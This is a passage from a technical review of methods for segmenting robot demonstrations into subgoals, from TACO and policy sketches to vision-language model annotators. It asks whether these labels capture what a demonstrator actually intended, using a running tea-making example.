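Here $\alpha_t(l)$ is the total probability of all the alignments that are on item $l$ of the list at frame $t$. Either the previous item has just stopped, or item $l$ was already under way and has continued. The formula adds the probabilities of these two cases and multiplies the sum by the probability that the policy for item $l$, $\pi_l$, would take the observed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For the tea recording, this requires at most 18,000 values.

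Shiarlis and colleagues compared TACO with two versions of a simpler method they built, which aligns the list first and then learns the policies. The table shows the share of time steps that each method labelled correctly, using the better of the two simpler versions for each task.

| Task | TACO | Align first, then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured destinations | 95.3% | 89.0% |
| Craft objects in a simple game | 95.6% | 57.1% |
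| Dial a PIN with a simulated robot arm | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| Dial a PIN using only camera images | 99.0% | 84.6% |

A mostly correct alignment could still produce skills that failed on longer tasks. In the PIN task without images, the methods that aligned the demonstrations before learning the skills labelled at least 90% of time steps correctly, but their robots never completed a five-digit PIN after training on four-digit ones. With 1,000 or more demonstrations, TACO's robots did better than robots trained on the true boundaries.

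The demonstrators were programs, and each list gave the subtasks in the order the program carried them out. TACO therefore found when the program pursued each subgoal, but did not have to find the subgoals themselves.

Behaviour can reveal some mistakes in a list. In the tea example, swapping milk and sugar lowers the total probability from 0.425 to 0.012, so the woman's actions favour the correct order by about 35 to 1. But changing "clean the mug" to "warm the mug" would not change this probability, because TACO would attach either name to the same movements.

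Omissions also cause errors because TACO assigns every frame to something on the list. If the list left out the rinse, TACO would have to assign those eight seconds to filling the kettle or adding the teabag. If the list included sugar on a day when she added none, TACO would still label at least one frame as adding sugar. Shiarlis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are highly structured and unlike natural human communication.

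### From sketches to sentences

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced the idea of a sketch. Its agents learned by trial and error, without demonstrations, and in the main crafting experiments they received a reward only for finishing a task. The sketches for making planks and making sticks both began with "get wood", so the agent learned a single policy for that step without being told what "get wood" meant.

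Agents given sketches completed 89% of the crafting tasks, while a method that discovered its own skills completed 47%. Given sketches for two new tasks, the agents completed 77% of their attempts without further training. An agent given the same sketches but using a single policy for everything completed 49% of the original tasks and 1% of the attempts at new ones. The benefit therefore depended on learning a separate policy for each named step. Because there was no demonstrator, these results can show that the structure was useful but not that it matched anyone's intention.

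Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, replaced the fixed names with ordinary sentences and needed them for fewer demonstrations. They used 21,000 demonstrations of simulated household tasks, 2,000 of them with written subtask descriptions but no boundaries between subtasks. Their method starts with rough segments based only on actions. It then repeatedly labels the segments in the other 19,000 demonstrations, updates its policies and adjusts the boundaries.

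With descriptions for about 10% of the demonstrations, the system predicted exactly the right actions for 56% of subtasks. Describing all the demonstrations raised this only to 58%, while providing the true alignments between sentences and actions raised it to 65%. Once the system had a modest number of descriptions, accurate alignments seem to have helped more than additional descriptions.

Although the system succeeded on subtasks, it completed no whole tasks without extra help with navigation. It completed 16.1% of them with a specialised navigation module and 40.4% with a planner that had accurate information about the rooms.

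Using so few descriptions also has a drawback when the aim is to recover intention. A model writes the labels for the other 90% of demonstrations, based on the overall goal and the actions in the current and next segments. If the described recordings showed people cleaning mugs, the model would probably label the tea maker's rinse as cleaning too.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, came closer to subgoals in the ordinary sense. They treat "collect wood" as a condition that is true or false of the world, not a pattern of movement. Their method searches for conditions that would make the demonstrator's actions nearly the most efficient way to satisfy the description. On crafting tasks, it succeeded 99.6% of the time on familiar combinations of steps and 97.8% on new ones. An inverse reinforcement learning method given the same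 descriptions succeeded 36.5% and 1.8% of the time.

However, the method needed a description of every demonstration, and it also searched for a plan at test time using a model of how the environment works. Part of its advantage over methods that only copied actions may therefore come from planning.

Luo and colleagues' definition of a subgoal fits purposeful actions better than habits. The method penalises a segment whose subgoal is already satisfied when the segment starts. If someone rinsed a clean mug out of habit and described this as "clean the mug", the algorithm might attach the phrase to something the rinse did change, such as the mug being wet, and so learn to recognise rinsed mugs rather than clean ones.

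The method also estimates which subgoals depend on others by counting which ones happen earlier. In the tea recording, the woman fills the kettle, rinses the mug and adds the teabag before she fills the mug with water. If she always does all three first, each gets a weight of one third as a possible precondition for filling the mug. So rinsing the mug counts as much as filling the kettle, although she only needs to fill the kettle to be able to pour hot water.

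### How much the language helps

Several newer robotics methods use language in similar ways. *Cortex* (2026) uses an ordered list of subtask names to find the boundaries between subtasks, but all demonstrations of a task share the same list. If the list put milk before sugar, it would not match a demonstration in which the person added sugar first.

In *AC-VLA*, the language model that splits the instruction also sets the number of subtasks, based on how complex the wording is. "Make tea" and "make tea with milk and one sugar" might therefore give different numbers of subtasks for the same recording.

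More informative language can improve control. *SWAM* (2026) reports that detailed descriptions of the manipulation, information about the surroundings and separate language for each subtask all helped robots generalise. It also reports that the language needed to match the video accurately.

*Language-Forcing* (2026) compared different kinds of description for training a humanoid robot. Captions of a future image improved its success rate, and descriptions that included progress on the task added another 5.6 percentage points. With these descriptions and 70% of the demonstrations, the robot succeeded 69.64% of the time, about the same as the 68.39% it achieved with all the demonstrations and no language.

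But a vision-language model wrote those descriptions from the recorded images, and another model wrote the narrations in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) the same way. Neither model had access to the demonstrators' private intentions. Their descriptions can help a robot by pointing out what matters in the images or by drawing on general knowledge of such tasks, but they are not independent evidence of what a particular person intended.

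When every demonstration had subtask descriptions, Sharma and colleagues' system completed 53% of subtasks, while a model that received only the overall goal completed 25%. The evidence that language improves segmentation is less direct. TACO and the methods it was compared with all received the same ordered lists, so its alignment scores show that it uses the lists better, but not how much worse the segments would have been without them.

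### What speakers leave out

People usually leave out what they expect a listener to know. Someone asking for tea doesn't mention switching on the kettle, and someone narrating the task might skip it too. An algorithm that relied on the words alone would omit a clear subgoal, even though the speaker and listener understood each other.

Speakers also choose how much detail to give, though researchers often make that choice for them. Annotators for *EgoLife* (2025), a dataset of daily life, talked without pausing over video slowed to 80% of its normal speed. This produced 361,000 short phrases averaging 2.65 seconds each, which a language model merged into 25,000 captions. At those rates, the 75-second tea recording would have about 28 phrases and two captions. At Ego4D's average of 13.2 sentences a minute, it would have 16 or 17 sentences.

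These numbers don't show how many subgoals the tea maker had. In HD-EPIC, 81% of the narrations are unique sentences, compared with 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS. One describes picking a plate from a pile with the right hand, and another describes picking one from a lower shelf with the left. This detail is useful for training a robot, but the person may have used whichever hand was free.

Sharma and colleagues instead removed detail. They replaced instructions such as "go to the glass on the table to your left" with "find a glass", because their agent had to explore the rooms without being told where things were. This was a good reason, but the new sentences reflect what the agent needed to learn at least as much as what the original writers chose to say.

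The timing of speech is a separate problem. Suppose the tea maker describes each step three seconds after starting it, and an algorithm uses her speech to label the video. The label for adding milk would cover seconds 53–61 instead of 50–58, an intersection over union of 0.45. TACO avoids this error because it uses only the order of the steps. But people don't always mention steps in order. "Add the milk once you've taken the teabag out" mentions the milk first, although it comes second.

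A demonstrator can start work on a later subgoal before finishing an earlier one. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent has to mine gold and then craft a boat, and it collects wood for the boat on the way to the gold. The description is correct because the agent gets the gold before it finishes the boat, but the segment labelled "mine gold" also includes collecting wood for the boat. If the tea maker took out the milk on her way to get the teabags, dividing her actions into consecutive steps would create the same problem.

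### When the instructor and the performer want different things

An instruction states what the instructor wants, or one way to get it. In one of Andreas and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to cross a maze, and its sketch lists the directions to take. The listed route always works, but there may be a shorter one. A person who knew a shortcut might accept the destination as her goal but ignore the listed steps. Dividing her recording into those steps would then attribute to her subgoals that she had rejected.

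Someone can also follow every step without sharing the purpose behind it. Suppose a guest asks the tea maker to rinse the mug with hot water so that the tea stays warm. The tea maker may also want to keep the tea warm, or she may just want to do as she was asked. The guest's instruction and her movements would be the same either way.

An already hot mug could help here too. If she had adopted the guest's purpose, she would probably skip the rinse or ask whether it was still necessary. If she rinsed the mug anyway, she might only be complying, or she might think the guest had another reason for asking.

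## Vision-language models as annotators of demonstrations

Few demonstrators narrate what they are doing, and having people annotate thousands of recordings is slow, so many researchers use a vision-language model instead. For the tea recording, such a model might return "fill the kettle, rinse the mug, add a teabag", with a time for each step. These labels look like ones a person would write, but the model has no access to the woman's own account. It draws on both the video and what it learned in training about how people make tea, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

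### From a video to named steps

The systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly use some of these five steps, though not always in this order:

1. Sample frames. Software takes a still image every second or so, which gives about 75 images for the tea recording. Some newer models accept the video itself.
2. Ask for a list. A prompt asks the model which subtasks make up "make a cup of tea".
3. Locate each subtask. Another prompt asks when each one starts and ends.
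4. Check the result. The same model or a different one looks for problems, such as stirring before there is any water in the mug.
5. Merge similar labels. If one recording has "add milk" and another has "pour in the milk", both become "add milk".

*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, the relabelling study from June 2026, has the model list the subtasks before it receives the video. The opening image can change the list, because putting a bowl in a drawer takes two subtasks if the drawer is open and three if it is closed. The model then gets a second prompt, with three worked examples, to report which motions it observes and when. The researchers found that using two prompts worked better than requesting everything at once, though they judged the results by eye.

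That finding may not hold for newer models. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots that move around a home and handle objects. The system divides recordings without a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the whole recording, with the playback time printed on every frame, and returns clips that each contain either travel or one change to an object. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries were much less accurate with sampled frames, which GPT-5.4 would have needed, than with continuous video. The two studies used different models, prompts and recordings, so they don't show whether writing a list first still helps.

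It is also possible to find boundaries without asking for them. Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025), in *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, recorded people operating a simulated robot and had GPT-4V, an older model, caption every twentieth frame. A second model turned each caption into a vector $e_j$ of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Their method places a boundary between two neighbouring captions if

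$$\cos(e_j, e_{j+1}) < 0.65$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the captions diverge. In the tea recording, "She pours water" followed by "She holds a teabag" would probably produce a boundary. "She stirs the tea" followed by "The spoon moves around the mug" might also produce one, although the action hasn't changed. Suzuki and colleagues saw errors like this, where sentence structure affected the similarity score.

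Suzuki and colleagues also tested whether the robot's own measurements help, by adding joint angles, gripper opening and hand position to the prompt. They used 22 recordings, 10 of opening a door and 12 of moving a cereal box. The extra data lengthened the final descriptions from about 25 words to 35 on average, added details such as direction, and produced finer segments. Some of the new boundaries fell where the gripper opened or closed, much as a motion-based rule would place them. They report that the segments matched human intuition, but this was their own judgement. The threshold also affects the number of subtasks, and when they set it too high, people found the boundaries harder to interpret.

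### Letting the model choose the skills

In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (LAST), a forerunner of these systems, a language model first segmented each demonstration from a written goal and list of actions, without images. Each segment contained one to five actions. In one example, where the goal is to place a microwaved apple slice on a black table, the model might divide 44 actions into 13 segments, with names such as "Navigate to kitchen step 1". A second stage used the robot's observations to join these segments into longer skills, with a penalty that favoured a short description of the recordings.

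The second stage could merge pieces but not split them. Forty-four actions have 43 possible boundaries, which allow about 8.8 trillion divisions, while 13 pieces have only 12, which allow 4,096. Starting from pieces makes the search far easier and addresses a problem the researchers had seen with compression, which could still treat a long recording as a single skill. But if a subgoal ends in the middle of a piece, the second stage cannot add the missing boundary, whatever the observations show.

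*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more to the model. Its system, APPL, gives GPT-5.6 Sol twelve complete demonstrations of a task, including the robot's actions and any available images. The model chooses the number of skills, sets the boundaries between them separately in each recording, and sorts the segments into one dataset per skill. It chose three skills for three of the five tasks and four for the other two. For the task of exchanging blocks between a drawer and a pad, the skills were opening the drawer, moving the red block and inserting the blue one.

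Neighbouring segments in APPL overlap so that each skill's policy also learns from the end of the previous skill. In the tea recording, "lift out the teabag" might run from second 41 to 52 and "add milk" from 48 to 58. A demonstrator can turn to the next step while still finishing the last, so overlapping segments may describe her actions better than a single boundary. But APPL's prompt specifies substantial overlap because it helps one policy take over from another, and this instruction would be the same however sharply she separated the steps.

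A scripted planner produced APPL's demonstrations, so the planner's programmed stages could serve as a reference for the segment boundaries. But the main results measure the robot's success. When objects started outside the range in the demonstrations, APPL succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 10% for a single policy trained on whole demonstrations. Segmentation is only one of several differences between the two systems, so this result is weak evidence of where the boundaries should be.

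### A checker that never sees the recording

In MobiAgent, GPT-5.4 checks the segments that Gemini proposes. The main text describes a strict test of whether each clip matches its description and has the right boundaries, but the prompt in the appendix sets a much less demanding task. It gives the checker the goal and an ordered list of segments, each with a description, skill type and target object. According to the prompt, the checker does not watch the recording, and the list described there has no times.

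Such a checker could reject a list in which the woman stirs her tea before filling the mug, but it could not detect that she never stirred, or that "add milk" starts ten seconds late. It might also reject an accurate list, because its prompt includes instructions to reject contradictory orderings and to be cautious about ambiguous ones. If she dropped a second teabag into the mug, changed her mind and took it out, an accurate description might look like a mistake, while a list that left out the second teabag would pass. Liu and colleagues send rejected segments back for correction until they pass, so the process could make descriptions tidier than the performances they describe.

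Merging can remove other differences. MobiAgent groups descriptions by action and ignores the object or room. In one set of four household tasks, it used only six skills, such as "pick up" and "place in". This is efficient because a robot can learn to pick things up once and use the skill everywhere. The revised instructions still name the objects, but "warm the mug" and "brew the tea" could both become "pour water into the mug", which leaves out the reason for each pour.

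### How researchers judge the segments

The main evidence for these systems comes from looking at the segments or measuring how well robots perform afterwards, neither of which measures agreement with human labels.

| Source | What the model has when it names the subtasks | Main evidence for the segments |
|---|---|---|
| *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* | The goal and the actions in words | Faster learning on new tasks |
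| *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* | The instruction and the opening image | Inspection and robot success |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Separate images, with or without robot data | Inspection |
| *VOLT* | The whole video | Inspection, robot speed and robot success |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole video | Robot success and time saved |
| Jiang and colleagues (APPL) | Observations, actions and any available images | Robot success |

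Yan and colleagues showed that robots can do well with arbitrary segments, in their case ten equal parts. The relabelling study gives another reason to be cautious about success rates. In unfamiliar scenes with two goals, one robot policy completed one of the goals 50% of the time after training on the added segments and 13% of the time without them. Neither version ever completed both. The segments seem to have helped with the first part of a task, but we can't tell from this whether they matched the steps the original operators had in mind.

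The main practical reason to use these models is to save time. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person would need 28.9 hours to process 800 clips, while their system needs 0.82 hours. They assume that the person plays the recordings at double speed and that both produce clips of equal quality.

*VOLT* marks where a robot may move faster than the demonstrator. Its comparison is more controlled because it varied how the model labelled the recordings. In a plug-insertion task, a robot trained at the demonstrator's pace succeeded 53% of the time.

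| How Qwen3-VL labelled the recordings | Robot success |
|---|---|
| Larger model, with general guidance and examples from other tasks | 63.3% |
| The same model without examples | 48.3% |
| The same model without examples or guidance | 31.7% |
| Smaller model, with guidance and examples | 46.7% |

Without guidance, the larger model still recognised the correct order of events but tended to end each segment too early, so the robot sped up while it was still grasping the plug. A model that gets the order right may still misplace the boundaries, and it could often guess the order without the video.

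### When the demonstrator departs from the usual method

The main objection to these systems is that they may describe how people usually do a task instead of what the demonstrator did. The relabelling study is especially open to this objection because its list comes before the video.

Suppose the list for the tea recording leaves out the rinse. At the second prompt, the model would then have to find the listed steps in a video where the woman spends eight seconds on an unlisted one. It might add the rinse, but it might instead start "fill the mug" at second 14, because that is when hot water first goes into the mug, and so count the rinse as part of the brewing.

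The second prompt does leave room for correction, since it describes the listed subtasks as "possible" and asks the model to report what it observes. But one of the worked examples sets a poor precedent. The instruction is to put a white mug on the left plate, while the list and the sample answer both refer to the right plate. These could be the same plate described from opposite sides of the table, but the sample answer repeats the list without explaining the conflict.

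To measure how much this matters, researchers could record people who do familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. Forty people could write down their plans and then make tea. Half would use the usual method. The others would put the milk in first, heat the water in a microwave, or leave out sugar that the instruction had asked for. A model would then label every recording under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it would help to show |
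|---|---|---|
| Script only | The instruction and the opening image | How much the model can guess |
| List first | The same, followed by the video | Whether the model corrects its guesses |
| Video first | The video without the instruction | Whether the model notices unusual steps by itself |

Researchers should count the steps a model lists that never happened, and the steps it omits, separately for each group of demonstrators, because a single average could hide errors concentrated in one group. If 90 out of 100 people use the usual method, a model that always returns the usual list of steps will be right about those 90 without using any video. It will be wrong about the other ten, whose recordings contain information that the usual list lacks.

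One task in MobiAgent comes close to this test. The instruction is to put three cans of soda from the living room into the kitchen trash can. Most people would probably carry the cans to the kitchen. In the sequence that Liu and colleagues publish as representative, the robot's operator instead picks up the trash can, takes it to the soda, puts in the cans one at a time and sets the trash can down. The labels describe this method step by step.

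Gemini had the video when it wrote those labels, so a vision-language model can sometimes handle an unusual method. This is encouraging, but one sequence can't show how often the model succeeds, and Liu and colleagues did not choose the task to test unusual behaviour. The video also clearly shows the trash can moving across the room, whereas an unusual purpose may leave no visible trace. If the person making tea rinses the mug from habit, a model that has learned that people warm their mugs could still write "warm the mug" after processing every frame.

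### What knowledge of ordinary purposes adds

Defenders of these models can reply that other methods lack knowledge of what people usually do. In one of VOLT's recordings, a robot carries a tower of loose wooden blocks to a platform. SAIL, which measures how complicated the robot's path is, marked the whole transfer as safe to speed up because the path was straight. DemoSpeedup, which measures how predictable the robot's actions are, kept switching between marking the transfer as safe to speed up and not safe. The tower fell apart with both methods. VOLT kept the demonstrator's pace because its model took into account that the blocks could fall.

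These labels concern speed rather than subgoals, and the researchers selected the example, but the same kind of knowledge can help identify a purpose. A method that follows the tea maker's hand would treat her two pours from the kettle as alike. A vision-language model can use the fact that the first water ends up in the sink, and the general knowledge that people don't brew tea and then pour it away before drinking any. It can also label the milk correctly without any earlier recordings of her kitchen.

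This knowledge may provide some of the information that behaviour alone cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer needs assumptions about what people reasonably want, and human writing contains many such assumptions. Guessing the usual purpose of an action is also usually right, because most people who do it have that purpose. It would be unreasonable to reject the label "add milk" just because a few people might pour milk into tea for some other reason.

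But a system should revise its assumption about the usual purpose when it sees new evidence. Suppose 95% of people who swirl hot water in a mug want to clean or warm it, and the other 5% do it from habit, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a purpose. Now the tea maker takes a clean, hot mug straight from the dishwasher and rinses it. If someone with a purpose would do this one time in 20, and someone with the habit 19 times in 20, the odds fall to even. A system that labels every swirl "warm the mug" would miss this change, even if the label was sensible at first.

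The starting figure may also be wrong. Recipes and instructions explain why someone should warm a mug, but people seldom write about steps they repeat for no current reason. A model trained on this material could therefore underestimate how common habits are, as human observers may.

### When two models agree

Researchers might try to catch mistakes by running a second model and keeping only the labels on which both agree. Like a majority vote among annotators, this check helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

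| How the models' mistakes are related | Share of agreed labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 94% |
| Both wrong on the same 10% of steps, otherwise unrelated | 86% |
| Always the same | 80% |

In the last case, the second model adds no information. Models from different companies can come close to that case because their training data probably contains many of the same written descriptions of everyday tasks. If most of those descriptions say that people rinse mugs to warm them, several models may give that reason for a woman who rinses hers from habit. Their agreement would reflect what people usually write about rinsing mugs and would be very little evidence of why she does it.

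MobiAgent's two models are even less independent, because the second receives the first's answer but not the video. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the subgoals and judged whether the actions fitted them. These checks can find a badly formed list, but they are not separate observations of the demonstrator.

Agreement between two models that label a video would be more informative if neither had access to the other's answer and a third model received only the instruction. Suppose the two video models agree on 85% of steps, and each agrees with the third on 83%. Most of their agreement could then come from how the task is usually done rather than from the video. Steps that the third model did not predict are more informative. If both video models list a rinse that the third did not, they probably detected it in the recording, but both could still be wrong about why the demonstrator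 did it.
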